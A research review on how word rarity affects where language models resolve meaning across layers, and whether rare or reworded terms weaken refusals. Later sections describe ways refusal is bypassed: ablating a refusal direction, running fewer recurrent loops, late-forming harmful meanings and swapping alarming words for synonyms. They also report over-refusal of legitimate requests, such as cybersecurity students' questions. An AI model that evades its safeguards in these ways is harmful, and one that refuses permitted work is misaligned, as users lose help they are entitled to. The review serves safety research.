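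We have good reason to distrust the logit lens in early layers. Belrose and colleagues found that its average predictions differ from the model's average final predictions by 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had a much smaller gap. The researchers also removed the directions in the residual stream that mattered most to the tuned lens, and found that these tended to matter a lot to the model's own output.

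The tuned lens could still make early layers appear to guess the next word when they don't. If a layer held no information about the next word, the trained lens would ignore that layer and always return the model's average final prediction. Common words rank highest in that average, so they would look like the layer's top guesses.

Gupta and colleagues ran two checks for such a bias. In the first, the average probability that the lens gave each token was close to the average at the final layer. This shows that the lens does not give common words too much weight overall, but a lens that always returned the average would pass too. In the second, more informative check, they retrained the lens with the influence of "the" on its training reduced by a factor of 1,000, so that "the" counted no more than a much rarer token. "The" was still the second most frequent guess in the early layers, so the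 vectors themselves seem to favor it, although this check covered only one word.

The lenses may also have had too little training. Both Gupta and colleagues and Riccio and Maturo used lenses that Belrose and colleagues had released. Riccio and Maturo report that a 2025 revision of the tuned-lens paper calls these lenses "severely undertrained". Better-trained lenses might find some predictions in earlier layers. The original paper describes 250 training steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total, so a word that occurs once per million tokens would appear only about 66 times. Some rare words may therefore seem to settle late because the lens was trained on few examples of them, although the lens applies the same correction to every word and can partly learn it from common ones.

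Lioubashevski and colleagues used the logit lens because the tuned lens learns to imitate the final prediction, so it could hide how lower-ranked candidates develop in the middle of the network. Hu and colleagues found similar patterns with both lenses on the models where they could compare them. But in Riccio and Maturo's study, the gain in predicting reading times fell from 0.26 to 0.01 millinats when they used the logit lens throughout and left out the readout before the first layer.

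Whether a word appears to settle gradually or abruptly can also depend on the model. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, applied the logit lens to three small models as they completed 3,085 sentences. In Pythia-160M, the probability of the words people had suggested rose gradually from layer to layer. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, it changed sharply between the last two readouts. This difference arises partly because the models convert vectors into words differently.

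### From predicted words to concepts

Gupta and colleagues, like Riccio and Maturo, used much older and smaller models than today's leading chatbots, and they left reasoning models to future work. Hu and colleagues included a far larger model, but they varied the competition between answers rather than their rarity. The evidence on frequency comes from English text, so it does not show whether a model settles later on words in a language that was rare in its training data.

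Most of the models were base models, which have had no training as assistants, though this may not matter much for the lens. Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chatbot made from the same model. On conversations about helpfulness and harm, it worked about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. This shows that the lens still works for decoding the model's predictions after chat training, but not that safety decisions settle at the same depth as ordinary words.

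Rarity can also cause problems unrelated to depth. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Niu and colleagues finding that a mechanism for copying tokens from earlier in the text worked less well for rare tokens, even though the copying rule is the same for every token and doesn't depend on what the token means. A model could therefore handle a rare name badly even if it settled on the name at the usual layer.

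The largest remaining gap in the evidence is that predicting a word is different from understanding one. In the warfarin example, a lens applied at the end of the obscure brand name might show "with" or a question mark. It could show the same guess whether the model had worked out by layer 10 that the brand contains ibuprofen or never worked it out. Brain recordings offer a hint about words being read. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) found that decoding worked best with a model's first two layers for frequent words and its middle layers for rare ones. But this shows which layers best match the reader's brain activity, and the model may have finished processing a word in an earlier or later layer.

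## How well do models understand the rare words they read?

To use an obscure brand name, a model first has to join its pieces into one word and retrieve stored information about it. That information then has to reach later tokens, such as those of the question about warfarin, early enough for the model to use it. A rare name could cause problems at any of these steps.

### Joining the pieces

Tokenizers build their vocabularies by merging letters that often occur together, so models receive rare words in pieces. One model received "Libertarian" as "Libert" and "arian". *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes research that found neurons in that model that responded to the whole word. Other work found that early layers also join separate words into a single name, such as "Beats Music".

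Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this joining step by step in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They took 8,933 words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, split them artificially, and compared the vector at the last piece with the vector the model forms when the same word arrives whole. They call the similarity canonicity:

$$\text{canonicity}=\frac{h_{\text{split}}\cdot h_{\text{whole}}}{\lVert h_{\text{split}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{whole}}\rVert}$$

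Both vectors come from near the end of the network. A value close to 1 means the model has rebuilt the word. "Poor" scored 0.91 when split into "po" and "or", but "error" scored only 0.48 when split into "err" and "or". The model's top guess for the next token was the same after the split word as after the whole word 78% of the time for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth.

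Most of the joining of a word's pieces starts in the second layer. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, carries a weak signal from the first piece to the last. The layer's feedforward network, which works on one position at a time, then combines that signal with the last piece. When Busigin and Pinter copied only the attention output from a successful word into a failed one with the same last piece, the result moved 53% of the way toward the successful word. Two-piece words took about three layers to join, and six-piece words took about seven. The same two steps occurred in all twelve models they tested, although some older designs spread them over five to ten layers.

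A model can misread a word when it fails to join the word's pieces. Llama 2 handled "advanced" well when it was split into "ad" and "vanced", but when it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" or "iet" next, apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

But "advanced" is a common word that the tokenizer never splits this way in ordinary text, so the model had little practice joining those pieces. The tokenizer usually splits a rare name into the same pieces each time, so the model may have learned to join them. Busigin and Pinter could not test this because their method needs a whole-word version for comparison, which rare names don't have.

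Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested words that naturally consist of several tokens. They took the vector at a word's last token, inserted it into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word, and checked whether it did. For most words that passed, a vector from the first three to five layers was enough, though a few needed up to 15 layers. For 23% of the words, no layer's vector worked. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's internal vocabulary, but they did not sort them by frequency. The model could also spread a word's meaning over several positions, since later positions can attend to all of the word's tokens, not just the last.

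When a model fails to join a word's tokens, it can also fail to retrieve facts it has stored about that word. Kaplan and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B for the capitals of countries. It answered 95% correctly when each country's name was a single token and 88% when they split the name in two. They then deleted the feedforward updates that carried the country's name, which occurred in only about 5% of layers, and accuracy fell to 41%. Deleting the same number of random updates left it at 74%. To a user, the extra errors would look like missing knowledge, even though the model had stored most of these capitals.

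### Where frequency shows up in the layers

In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) provide early evidence of how a word's frequency affects the way a model represents it. They studied BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, older models with 12 layers each. For every layer, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the vectors of words in ordinary text and measured how unusual each word's vector was. In the lower layers, common words lay near the center of the distribution and rare words near the edge. This pattern weakened in higher layers and eventually disappeared in XLNet.

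The effect of frequency could fade because early layers mostly represent which token the model has read, while later layers represent what it means in context. Rare words would then look unusual in early layers and more like common words in later ones. The effect could also fade because other differences between the vectors grow larger. Li and colleagues say the cause is unclear, and their measure does not test whether a model gets the meaning of a rare word right.

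For phrases, the effect of frequency can instead grow in later layers. In *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) trained classifiers to recognize the word "up" from a model's vectors and applied them to phrases such as "pick up". In OLMo 3 7B and three smaller text models, the "up" in more common phrases resembled the ordinary word less, and this effect was stronger in later layers. Houghton and colleagues take this as a sign that models store common phrases as units. If the same applies to names, a model's representation of a little-known product name made of ordinary words might keep too much of their everyday meaning.

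*Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* offers less direct evidence. It recorded one participant's brain activity while they read about 250,000 words, and trained decoders to match each half-second of activity to the vector that Llama 3.1 8B had formed for the same word. The match was best at the model's first two layers for frequent words and at a middle layer (8 or 15, depending on the decoder) for rare words.

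"Rare" here means that a word seldom occurred in the texts the participant read, not in the model's training data. Vectors in the middle layers also contain more of the surrounding passage, which could make an unusual word easier to pick out even if the model had understood it in a much earlier layer. The result therefore doesn't show that the model needs more layers to understand rare words.

### When the meaning comes too late

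At a middle layer of the network, a token can use only what the network has computed for earlier tokens by that depth. Consider the text "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank. Is it a financial institution?" The vector for "bank" needs some layers to incorporate the fishing rod, and the tokens of the question need to read that vector. If they read it too early, they may get the more familiar meaning, and the model may answer yes.

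Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, call this a race condition, a programming term for an error that occurs when two processes run in parallel but finish in the wrong order. They tested the idea mainly on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with questions about ambiguous words, countries whose capitals were renamed in the prompt, and the gender of people in various professions. The model did well when the clue was next to the question's subject, but much worse when the researchers added as many as five unrelated sentences.

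Several measurements suggest that the model uses the clue only in a limited range of layers. Attention from the question's tokens to words like "bank" was strongest in the middle layers. Blocking access to the clue reduced accuracy only when done in the first half of the network. From about layer 20 on, the researchers could tell from the model's internal state whether its answer would be right. A meaning the model worked out after that point had little effect on the answer.

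To test whether timing was the problem, Lepori and colleagues copied the vector for "bank" from a later layer into an earlier one, a technique called back-patching. Accuracy rose on all three kinds of question. It rose about as much when they kept the copied vector unchanged until it reached its original layer, so extra processing of the word did not cause the gain. Adding random noise to the vector helped much less.

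These gains overstate what a practical fix could achieve, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted the question as solved if any pair worked. Some wrong answers also had a different cause. When the model described its own vectors for the ambiguous word, the right meaning sometimes did not appear at any layer the researchers examined.

Questions that require two facts can fail in a similar way. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must first identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where a model knew both facts separately but failed to combine them. They recorded the layer at which the intermediate answer, John Lennon, first became readable at the word "Imagine". They then tried back-patching at the same position.

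| Model | Average layer when the final answer was right | Average layer when it was wrong | Wrong answers that back-patching could correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% |

The intermediate answer came later in failed cases for four of the six models, but slightly earlier for the other two. The averages leave out the 22% to 59% of cases in which the researchers could not read the intermediate answer at all. The last column is again an upper limit, since it counts a success with any pair of layers.

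The second step can also cause the failure. In the Llama models, back-patching the last token of the whole question corrected slightly more answers than back-patching the end of the first step. Biran and colleagues suggest that later layers may lack knowledge that earlier layers contain. If so, a model could identify Lennon correctly but in too late a layer to look up his spouse.

These two studies are the closest evidence that late processing can leave a result incomplete. In many cases the model had the necessary information, and moving it to an earlier layer corrected the answer. A question about warfarin and an obscure brand of ibuprofen has the same structure as the one about "Imagine", because the model must identify the brand as ibuprofen and then connect ibuprofen to the risk of bleeding.

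But neither study compared rare and common words. Lepori and colleagues used familiar words and varied the number of distracting sentences. Biran and colleagues chose intermediate answers with as many entries as possible in Wikidata, a public database of facts, so most were probably well known.

A delay caused by rarity could plausibly be long enough to make a model answer two-step questions wrongly. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, six-piece words took about four more layers to join than two-piece words. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer appeared three layers later on average when the final answer was wrong than when it was right. These figures come from different models and tasks, so they show only that the delays are similar in size. To test the link, someone would have to sort two-step questions by how common the names in them are, then check whether models fail more often on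 rarer names even when they know both facts.

Letting the model write out the first step would avoid much of the problem. Biran and colleagues expect this to work far better than back-patching, and current chatbots often write out such steps by default when they reason before answering.

### When the meaning is missing or weak

A model can also fail because it stored too little about a word in the first place. Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how the frequency of facts in training affects the form in which models represent them. For some relations, such as that between a country and its capital, a single linear formula takes the model from the vector of the subject, $s$, to that of the answer, $o$:

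$$o\approx Ws+b$$

The matrix $W$ and offset $b$ are the same for every subject. Merullo and colleagues found that such a formula consistently worked once a relation's subjects and answers had appeared together often enough in training, about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B and 2,000 times for GPT-J. It did not matter when in training these occurrences came. Some relations had a linear form at lower counts too, and a model can know a fact without representing it this way. Still, unlike the studies of lateness, this result links frequency to the quality of what a model stores.

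Compressing a model is another way to test how firmly it stores rare words. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, so that it can run on an ordinary computer. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 27 models with between 0.35 and 14 billion parameters on 429 rare English words, such as "recondite". The models had to define each word in one task and use it in sentences in another.

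Even small models could define most of these words before heavy compression. Of the 27 models, 15 stayed largely intact under the strongest compression, and these had initially defined 82% to 96% of the words correctly. The scoring was somewhat strict, so the true figures are probably higher. The median word on the list occurs about once in 4.6 million words of English, so a training text of 300 billion words would contain it about 65,000 times. The name of a brand sold in one small country might occur only a few dozen times, so good results on rare dictionary words are weak evidence of how well models understand such names.

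Heavy compression did the most damage to models with fewer than two billion parameters. The strongest setting cut the weights from 16 bits to about 2.6, and every model of this size lost between 20% and 67% of its correct definitions at the strongest setting available for it. Granite 4.0 H 1B correctly defined 84% of the words before compression and 48% after, but the share of its sentences that included the requested word only fell from 91% to 89%. Before compression, it correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Afterward, it said that "dirge" was not a recognized English word, but still used it in the sentence "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

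Including a word from the prompt is easier than defining it, so Singh and colleagues also compared definitions of rare and common words. Granite lost 44% of its correct definitions for rare words but only 12% for common words, and the drop for common words was not statistically significant. Six of the eight smallest models lost significantly more on rare words than on common ones. Among the rare words, Granite lost 57% of its correct definitions in the rarest third, compared with 37% in the least rare third.

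The most natural explanation is that small models store rare words so weakly that even moderate errors in the weights can erase them. Compression does not remove layers, so the models had as many steps as before to work out a word's meaning. Trouble combining word pieces is also an unlikely cause. Models with larger vocabularies should split fewer rare words, but vocabulary size hardly predicted the loss of definitions (a correlation of 0.12), while larger models clearly kept more of them (0.72). However, vocabulary size is only a rough guide to how a model splits a particular word, and Singh and colleagues did not examine the models' internal processing.

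The vulnerability of rare words may be specific to very small models under heavy compression. The standard 4-bit compression caused no significant loss of definitions in models with one billion parameters or more. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Wu and colleagues in which compressed models with eight or nine billion parameters lost more accuracy on questions about popular entities than about rare ones.

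### Brand names and generic names

Drug names allow a cleaner test, because a brand name and a generic name can refer to the same medicine. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant et al., 2024) swapped these names in medical exam questions, with help from physicians. The correct answers stayed the same, but the models' accuracy fell by 1–10%.

This shows that models do not treat the two names as fully equivalent, but it doesn't show that rarity is the cause. Advil, for example, is a well-known brand name. Gallifant and colleagues also found that exam questions had leaked into widely used training data. A model that had memorized the original wording could do worse after any change to it, even if it knew both names equally well.

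Later studies help explain why an unfamiliar generic name may cause less trouble than an unfamiliar brand name. *What's in a Name?* found, using invented drugs, that models infer a lot from familiar endings. "Ibuprofen", for example, shares its ending with "ketoprofen" and "flurbiprofen", which are painkillers of the same type. A brand name usually offers no such clue, so a model that never learned which drug the brand contains cannot work it out from the pieces of the name, even if it joins them correctly. Rayeed and colleagues found that models made good use of contraindications once they had a passage stating them, which also suggests that the models lacked knowledge.

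Asking the model separately what the obscure painkiller contains would narrow down the cause. The model might name the ingredient correctly and also be able to state that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin, but omit the warning unless it first writes down the ingredient. That would resemble the failures in *Hopping Too Late*, and back-patching could test whether the model identified the ingredient too late. If the model cannot name the ingredient even when that is the only question, it has either failed to combine the parts of the name or never stored the fact, and only examining its early layers could show which.

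The errors traced to late processing so far mainly involve familiar words and well-documented facts. For rare words, the evidence suggests that missing or weakly stored knowledge is the more likely cause. Both problems could still affect a rare name, since a model that barely knows what a brand contains may also take longer to retrieve that knowledge.

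## Where is a refusal decided, and do uncommon words weaken it?

Chat models usually refuse in the first few words of an answer, so researchers look for the decision in the model's internal state just before the answer begins. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a simple way to read and change that state. They gave a chat model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens between the user's message and the answer. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

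$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They calculated this difference for every layer and each of those tokens in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they kept the one that changed refusal most effectively without disturbing other behavior. Removing this direction from the residual stream sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused a request about the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

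Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If harmful instructions average (5, 3) and harmless ones average (1, 0), the refusal direction is the difference, (4, 3). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.8, 0.6). A prompt's position along this direction is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second, which is 5.8 for the average harmful prompt and 0.8 for the average harmless one.

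Suppose the model refuses whenever this value exceeds the midpoint, 3.3. A harmful request with a rare name might land at (3, 1), which gives 3.0, so the model would answer it. But it might instead land at (1, 7), which is far from both averages and still gives 5.0, so the model would refuse. An unusual vector therefore doesn't always give a low value. The hypothesis holds only if rare words move a prompt toward the harmless end of this direction.

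A single direction also leaves out some kinds of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds, including refusals to assist with crimes and replies that a request is incomplete. Many of the directions differed considerably, but adding any of them made the models refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. With the direction for safety refusals removed, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. A model that doesn't understand a rare harmful term might therefore still decline because the request seems incomplete.

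### Reading harm and writing a refusal

Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from all layers at once, which does not show where in the model a refusal is decided. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for the weights responsible for refusals. They copied parts of two safety-trained models into matching models without that training, then tested the hybrids on harmful requests that only the safety-trained models had refused. Copying the feedforward networks restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. They also copied the feedforward networks in blocks of four layers, adding whichever block helped most at each step. In all six searches, across models with 28 and 32 layers, they added layers 8–11 first.

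Other layers also affect refusals. In the 28-layer model, copying the whole second half of the network restored 18 of 30 refusals on one test, compared with 10 for the first half. In the 32-layer model, copying the second half restored none on the same test.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026) distinguished recognizing harm from producing a refusal in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. They compared 18 base models with their chat versions, training classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using what each layer adds to the residual stream. The classifiers detected harm best from the attention updates, especially in early layers. They could already detect it in the base models, and chat training did not consistently make it easier to detect.

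To measure refusal, Weng and colleagues decoded the residual stream $h$ before and after each update. They compared the scores $z$ of a set of refusal tokens $R$ with those of a set of compliance tokens $C$:

$$\text{RES}(h)=\log\sum_{r\in R}e^{z_r(h)}-\log\sum_{c\in C}e^{z_c(h)}$$

An update counts as writing refusal if it raises this value more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. In all 18 pairs, chat training strengthened the feedforward networks' writing of refusal. It also moved this writing toward the output. The last quarter of the network contributed a median of 23% before chat training and 64% after. The measure works much like the logit lens, so it may miss a decision that the model has made in a middle layer but not yet turned into words.

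The two results are compatible if the decision to refuse is largely made in the middle layers and expressed in the late ones. *HARC* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B the directions for harmfulness and refusal were most similar around layer 12 and least similar in layers 20 to 28. In Gemma 2 9B, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that suppressing one component at layer 31 changed first-person refusals into impersonal warnings, so late layers affect at least how a refusal is phrased.

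The layer at which a refusal is decided varies between model families. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) removed harmful content from the model's internal state at different layers. In Llama, this reduced refusal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but not at layer 16, which suggests that the refusal had already been decided by then. In OLMo, the removal still reduced refusal at layer 16.

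*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, by Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), studies models that pass text through the same block of layers several times, which lets researchers vary the amount of processing directly. One of them, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, normally runs four of these loops. After one loop, a classifier applied to its internal state ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 97% of the time, compared with 99% after all four. When the model ran two loops instead of four, its accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 78% to 69%, while the share of harmful requests it helped with rose from 3.8% to 20.5%.

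In these models, refusing takes more processing than recognizing harm. This gap seems to depend on the training, because Azizi and colleagues largely solved the problem by doing safety training at randomly chosen depths. Huginn-0125, a second model family trained this way, helped with at most 4% of harmful requests at any depth from 1 to 32 loops, compared with up to 19.4% under standard safety training.

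Even an ordinary model at full depth can detect harm in a request without refusing it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) decoded a medical model's internal state as it read unsafe clinical requests. Signs of concern appeared for 11 of the 14 requests it refused, for the six harmful requests it answered, and for none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of refusal mostly appeared only after it began writing its response.

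### What if the meaning arrives after the decision?

If a model has decided by layer 12 whether to refuse, a rare name whose meaning forms at layer 18 comes too late to affect that decision, even though later layers still have to express it. This is a version of the race condition that Lepori and colleagues found for ambiguous words.

*In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) comes closest to showing that rare words can escape refusal because their meanings form too late. In Llama 3 8B, harmful meanings that the model had to infer from context formed only after layer 12, the layer whose refusal direction worked best. The paper also suggests that the internal state may instead mix a harmless and a harmful meaning, with the harmful part strong enough to shape the answer but too weak to trigger a refusal. The words tested were not rare, so this is evidence that a harmful meaning can escape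 refusal when it forms late, but not that the meanings of rare words form late.

Models probably identify most rare words early enough to affect the decision to refuse. When a word's tokens joined successfully in the tests by Kaplan and colleagues, they usually did so within a few layers. Retrieving facts about a name can take longer. *CaKE* (2025) examined two-step questions that models got wrong and found that the intermediate answer, when it appeared at all, typically appeared around layer 21 of Llama 3. If a model has to look up the fact that makes a rare name harmful, it could retrieve that fact too late to affect a decision made before layer 16.

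Because refusals are written in the late layers, a meaning that forms slowly has more time to influence the outcome, but only if those layers still use the meaning instead of just carrying out an earlier decision. In six reasoning models, Weng and colleagues found little refusal writing during the reasoning and a sharp rise just before the answer. A model that spells out what a rare term means while reasoning could therefore still refuse.

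To confirm the timing argument, researchers would need pairs of names for the same dangerous thing, one common and one rare, that the model can define equally well in a separate conversation. The two names should also have similar numbers of tokens. For each name, researchers would record the layer at which its meaning becomes readable at the end of the prompt. They would also need to find the last layer at which changing the harmful content still changes refusal, which they could do using the method from *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. If the timing argument is right, refusal should drop mainly for names whose meaning becomes readable after that layer.

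Researchers could test the cause by copying the finished meaning of the rare name from a later layer into an earlier one, a method called back-patching that Biran and colleagues used on two-step questions. If refusal returned, the meaning may have formed too late, or the early signal may have been too weak. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) interprets back-patching as compensating for knowledge that early layers recalled only weakly. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could also strengthen the signal already in the early layer without adding anything from later ones. If that restored refusal equally well, the cause would be a weak signal rather than late formation.

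The test also needs harmless requests containing rare names, because otherwise an intervention that makes the model refuse everything would appear to succeed. And it should measure recognition of harm separately from refusal. In *SafeDepth* (2026), harm was already readable at layer 16, yet skipping a single later layer could turn a refusal into a harmful answer. A rare name could make refusal less likely in the later layers even if the model had already recognized the danger.

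### A refusal score for 71,583 words

The most detailed evidence on individual words comes from Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They tested eight chat models with up to 27 billion parameters, five from the Qwen3.5 family and one each from Llama, Gemma and Phi. They first took 130 harmful prompts that every model had answered at least some of the time and added an unrelated alarming word to the end of each. This raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

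A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests mixes what people ask for with the words they use. To isolate the effect of words, Zhang and colleagues took 96 prompts and appended 24 pairs of words to each. Every pair had one alarming word and one neutral word of the same length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They then split the difference between the two internal states, for prompt $p$ and word pair $w$, into four parts:

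$$D_{pw}=\mu+A_p+B_w+I_{pw}$$

Here $\mu$ is the shift that all the alarming words share, $A_p$ depends on the prompt, $B_w$ on the word, and $I_{pw}$ on the combination of the two. In Qwen3.5-4B, the shared shift accounted for 30% of the total squared difference and the word-specific part for 15%, so different alarming words push the model in much the same direction. Adding $\mu$ to the internal state raised refusal in all eight models, and subtracting it lowered refusal.

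Zhang and colleagues then scored 71,583 words by appending each one to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse and measuring how far it moved the model along this direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest. About 70% of all words scored below zero, mostly by a small amount. The researchers scored words separately for each of the other seven models, using eight prompts per model.

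The scores predicted behavior on new prompts. When the researchers appended 40 words from across the range of scores, the rank correlation between a word's score and its effect on refusal was between 0.54 and 0.96, depending on the model. The researchers' intuitions were less accurate. Words they picked by hand because they sounded reassuring, such as educational or professional terms, did not lower refusal.

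Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model recognizes a word early but adds its effect on refusal late. They examined this only in Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers. A word's input vector predicted the word's score with a rank correlation of 0.78 before any layer had processed it. But nearly all of the shift along the refusal direction came from layer 18 onward, and feedforward networks contributed 73% of it. The late effect is better established than the early recognition, because a classifier may extract information from the input vector that the model has not yet used.

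If this pattern holds for rare words, the model has until about the middle of the network to resolve their meaning. The list can't be used to check this because it leaves out the obscure names that matter most for the hypothesis. It includes only words that are a single token for the model and words among the 50,000 most frequent in English.

### Dependence on wording is not dependence on frequency

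Zhang and colleagues also took harmful prompts that the models refused and replaced the word that named the harm with a synonym without harmful associations. They found a suitable synonym for 64% of the prompts. For about a quarter, they found no word that kept the meaning without the association, and the rest failed other checks. When they replaced the word, the refusal rate fell by 8 to 23 percentage points, while the share of harmful answers rose by at most 4 points.

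Many of the new answers must therefore have been harmless. The models may have answered carefully without refusing, or the new word may have made the request milder. Milder requests explain a good part of the result. An AI judge that had not helped write the replacements found that only 58% of the harmful prompts still made the same request. On those prompts, the refusal rate fell by 1 to 11 points, compared with 1 to 4 points when an unimportant word was replaced in comparable control tests. Wording alone therefore does lower refusal in most models, but modestly.

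None of this shows that rare words lower refusal. The researchers chose substitutes because they lack harmful associations, and these can be more common than the words they replace. In a harmless question about how to "kill" a computer process, the obvious substitute is "stop", a common word. "Infanticide" is uncommon, yet it is among the ten highest-scoring words for Qwen3.5-4B.

One regression used a word's frequency, length and number of tokens to predict its score. The rank correlation was 0.46, well below the 0.78 for the input vector, and the contribution of frequency alone is unknown. This regression also used a second set of scores, measured on ordinary prompts that the model almost never refused. In that set, words such as "phytoplankton" scored high even though they did not raise refusal, so part of the correlation may be unrelated to refusal.

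A direct test would compare rare and common words that independent raters who know the words find equally alarming. If the rare words still produced less refusal, frequency would become a much better explanation. Researchers would still need to check separately whether the model knows what makes each rare word alarming, because it may never have learned this.

### Alarming words in harmless requests

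The same sensitivity to wording makes models refuse requests they should answer. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analyzed 2,390 legitimate requests that students made while defending computer systems in a US college competition. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of those that did not. They also refused more often when students said they had permission (21.8%) than when they didn't say so (11.6%), perhaps because people trying to misuse a model often say the same thing.

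The words alone explain only a small part of this. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 5% of the requests contained the listed words and that most refusals occurred without them. A classifier using only whether a request contained such words or mentioned permission scored 0.572 at predicting refusals, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One using a numerical summary of the whole prompt scored 0.827. Refusals therefore seem to have depended mostly on how much a request resembled an attack. The models tested were fairly old (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B), and the requests with and without alarming words differed in more than vocabulary.

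*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) compared harmful and harmless prompts with and without alarming words. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all the harmful prompts, with or without such words. It also refused 59% of the harmless prompts with alarming words and 8% of those without. This 51-point gap is an upper bound on the words' effect, because the two groups of harmless prompts came from different collections. SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less overall, refused 66% of harmful prompts with alarming words and 59% of those without.

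Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests because of ordinary phrases in them. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful parts from requests used in safety training. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about accessing the cabinet legally. Before the training, a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused 4% of these harmless requests. After training on a mixture of harmful requests to refuse and harmless ones to answer, it refused 71%. The rate fell to 45% as the researchers reworded the requests to be less like the training examples.

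Here too, distance from the training examples matters, not rarity. The wording furthest from the originals was vaguer but contained no unusual words, for example a request to "discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment". *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) used 10,000 prompts, grouped into close paraphrases, and found that models sometimes accept one version of a harmless request and refuse another, so even small changes in wording can matter.

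### Does rare wording lower both correct and mistaken refusals?

If rare words often lack the associations that trigger refusals, people who use them should meet fewer refusals, whether mistaken or correct. The model would be less likely to wrongly refuse a chemist who uses an obscure technical term, but also less likely to refuse someone who uses the term with bad intentions. In signal detection terms, this would mostly be a change in the model's criterion (how readily it refuses) rather than its sensitivity (how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones).

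Milder wording lowers refusal of both harmless and harmful requests, though not by equal amounts. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the most alarming word in harmless requests, refusal fell by 5 to 29 points across the eight models. In Qwen3.5-27B, it fell by 29 points for harmless requests and 8 for harmful ones, so the change did more good than harm. In Llama-3.2-3B, it fell by 5 points for harmless requests and 23 for harmful ones. That model had originally refused only 13% of the harmless requests, so it had few mistaken refusals to lose. Because the researchers selected harmful prompts that each model already refused, we can't fairly calculate sensitivity from these figures.

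Rare wording probably affects refusals less uniformly than milder wording does. An uncommon word for a notorious crime can be as alarming as a common one, while an obscure name for a dangerous substance may have no associations for the model, even if its meaning is just as harmful. Kwon's results suggest that the rest of the request is often enough to trigger a refusal, since one model refused every clearly harmful prompt that contained no alarming words. Rare wording should therefore prevent the most correct refusals when the rare term is the only sign of danger.

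Uncertainty can also make a model more cautious. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested models that controlled robots, and some of the trials involved a doll. In 69 cases, a model refused to handle the doll before moving the robot, and in 35 of those it refused because the object might have been a real infant. A model unsure what a rare word means could also refuse as a precaution, which would raise both kinds of refusal.

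### When a lack of understanding protects

A model that doesn't understand a rare harmful term may fail to refuse, but it also can't give much useful help. If it has never learned what a substance is, its instructions for making the substance will be vague or wrong, which makes the simplest version of the hypothesis less worrying.

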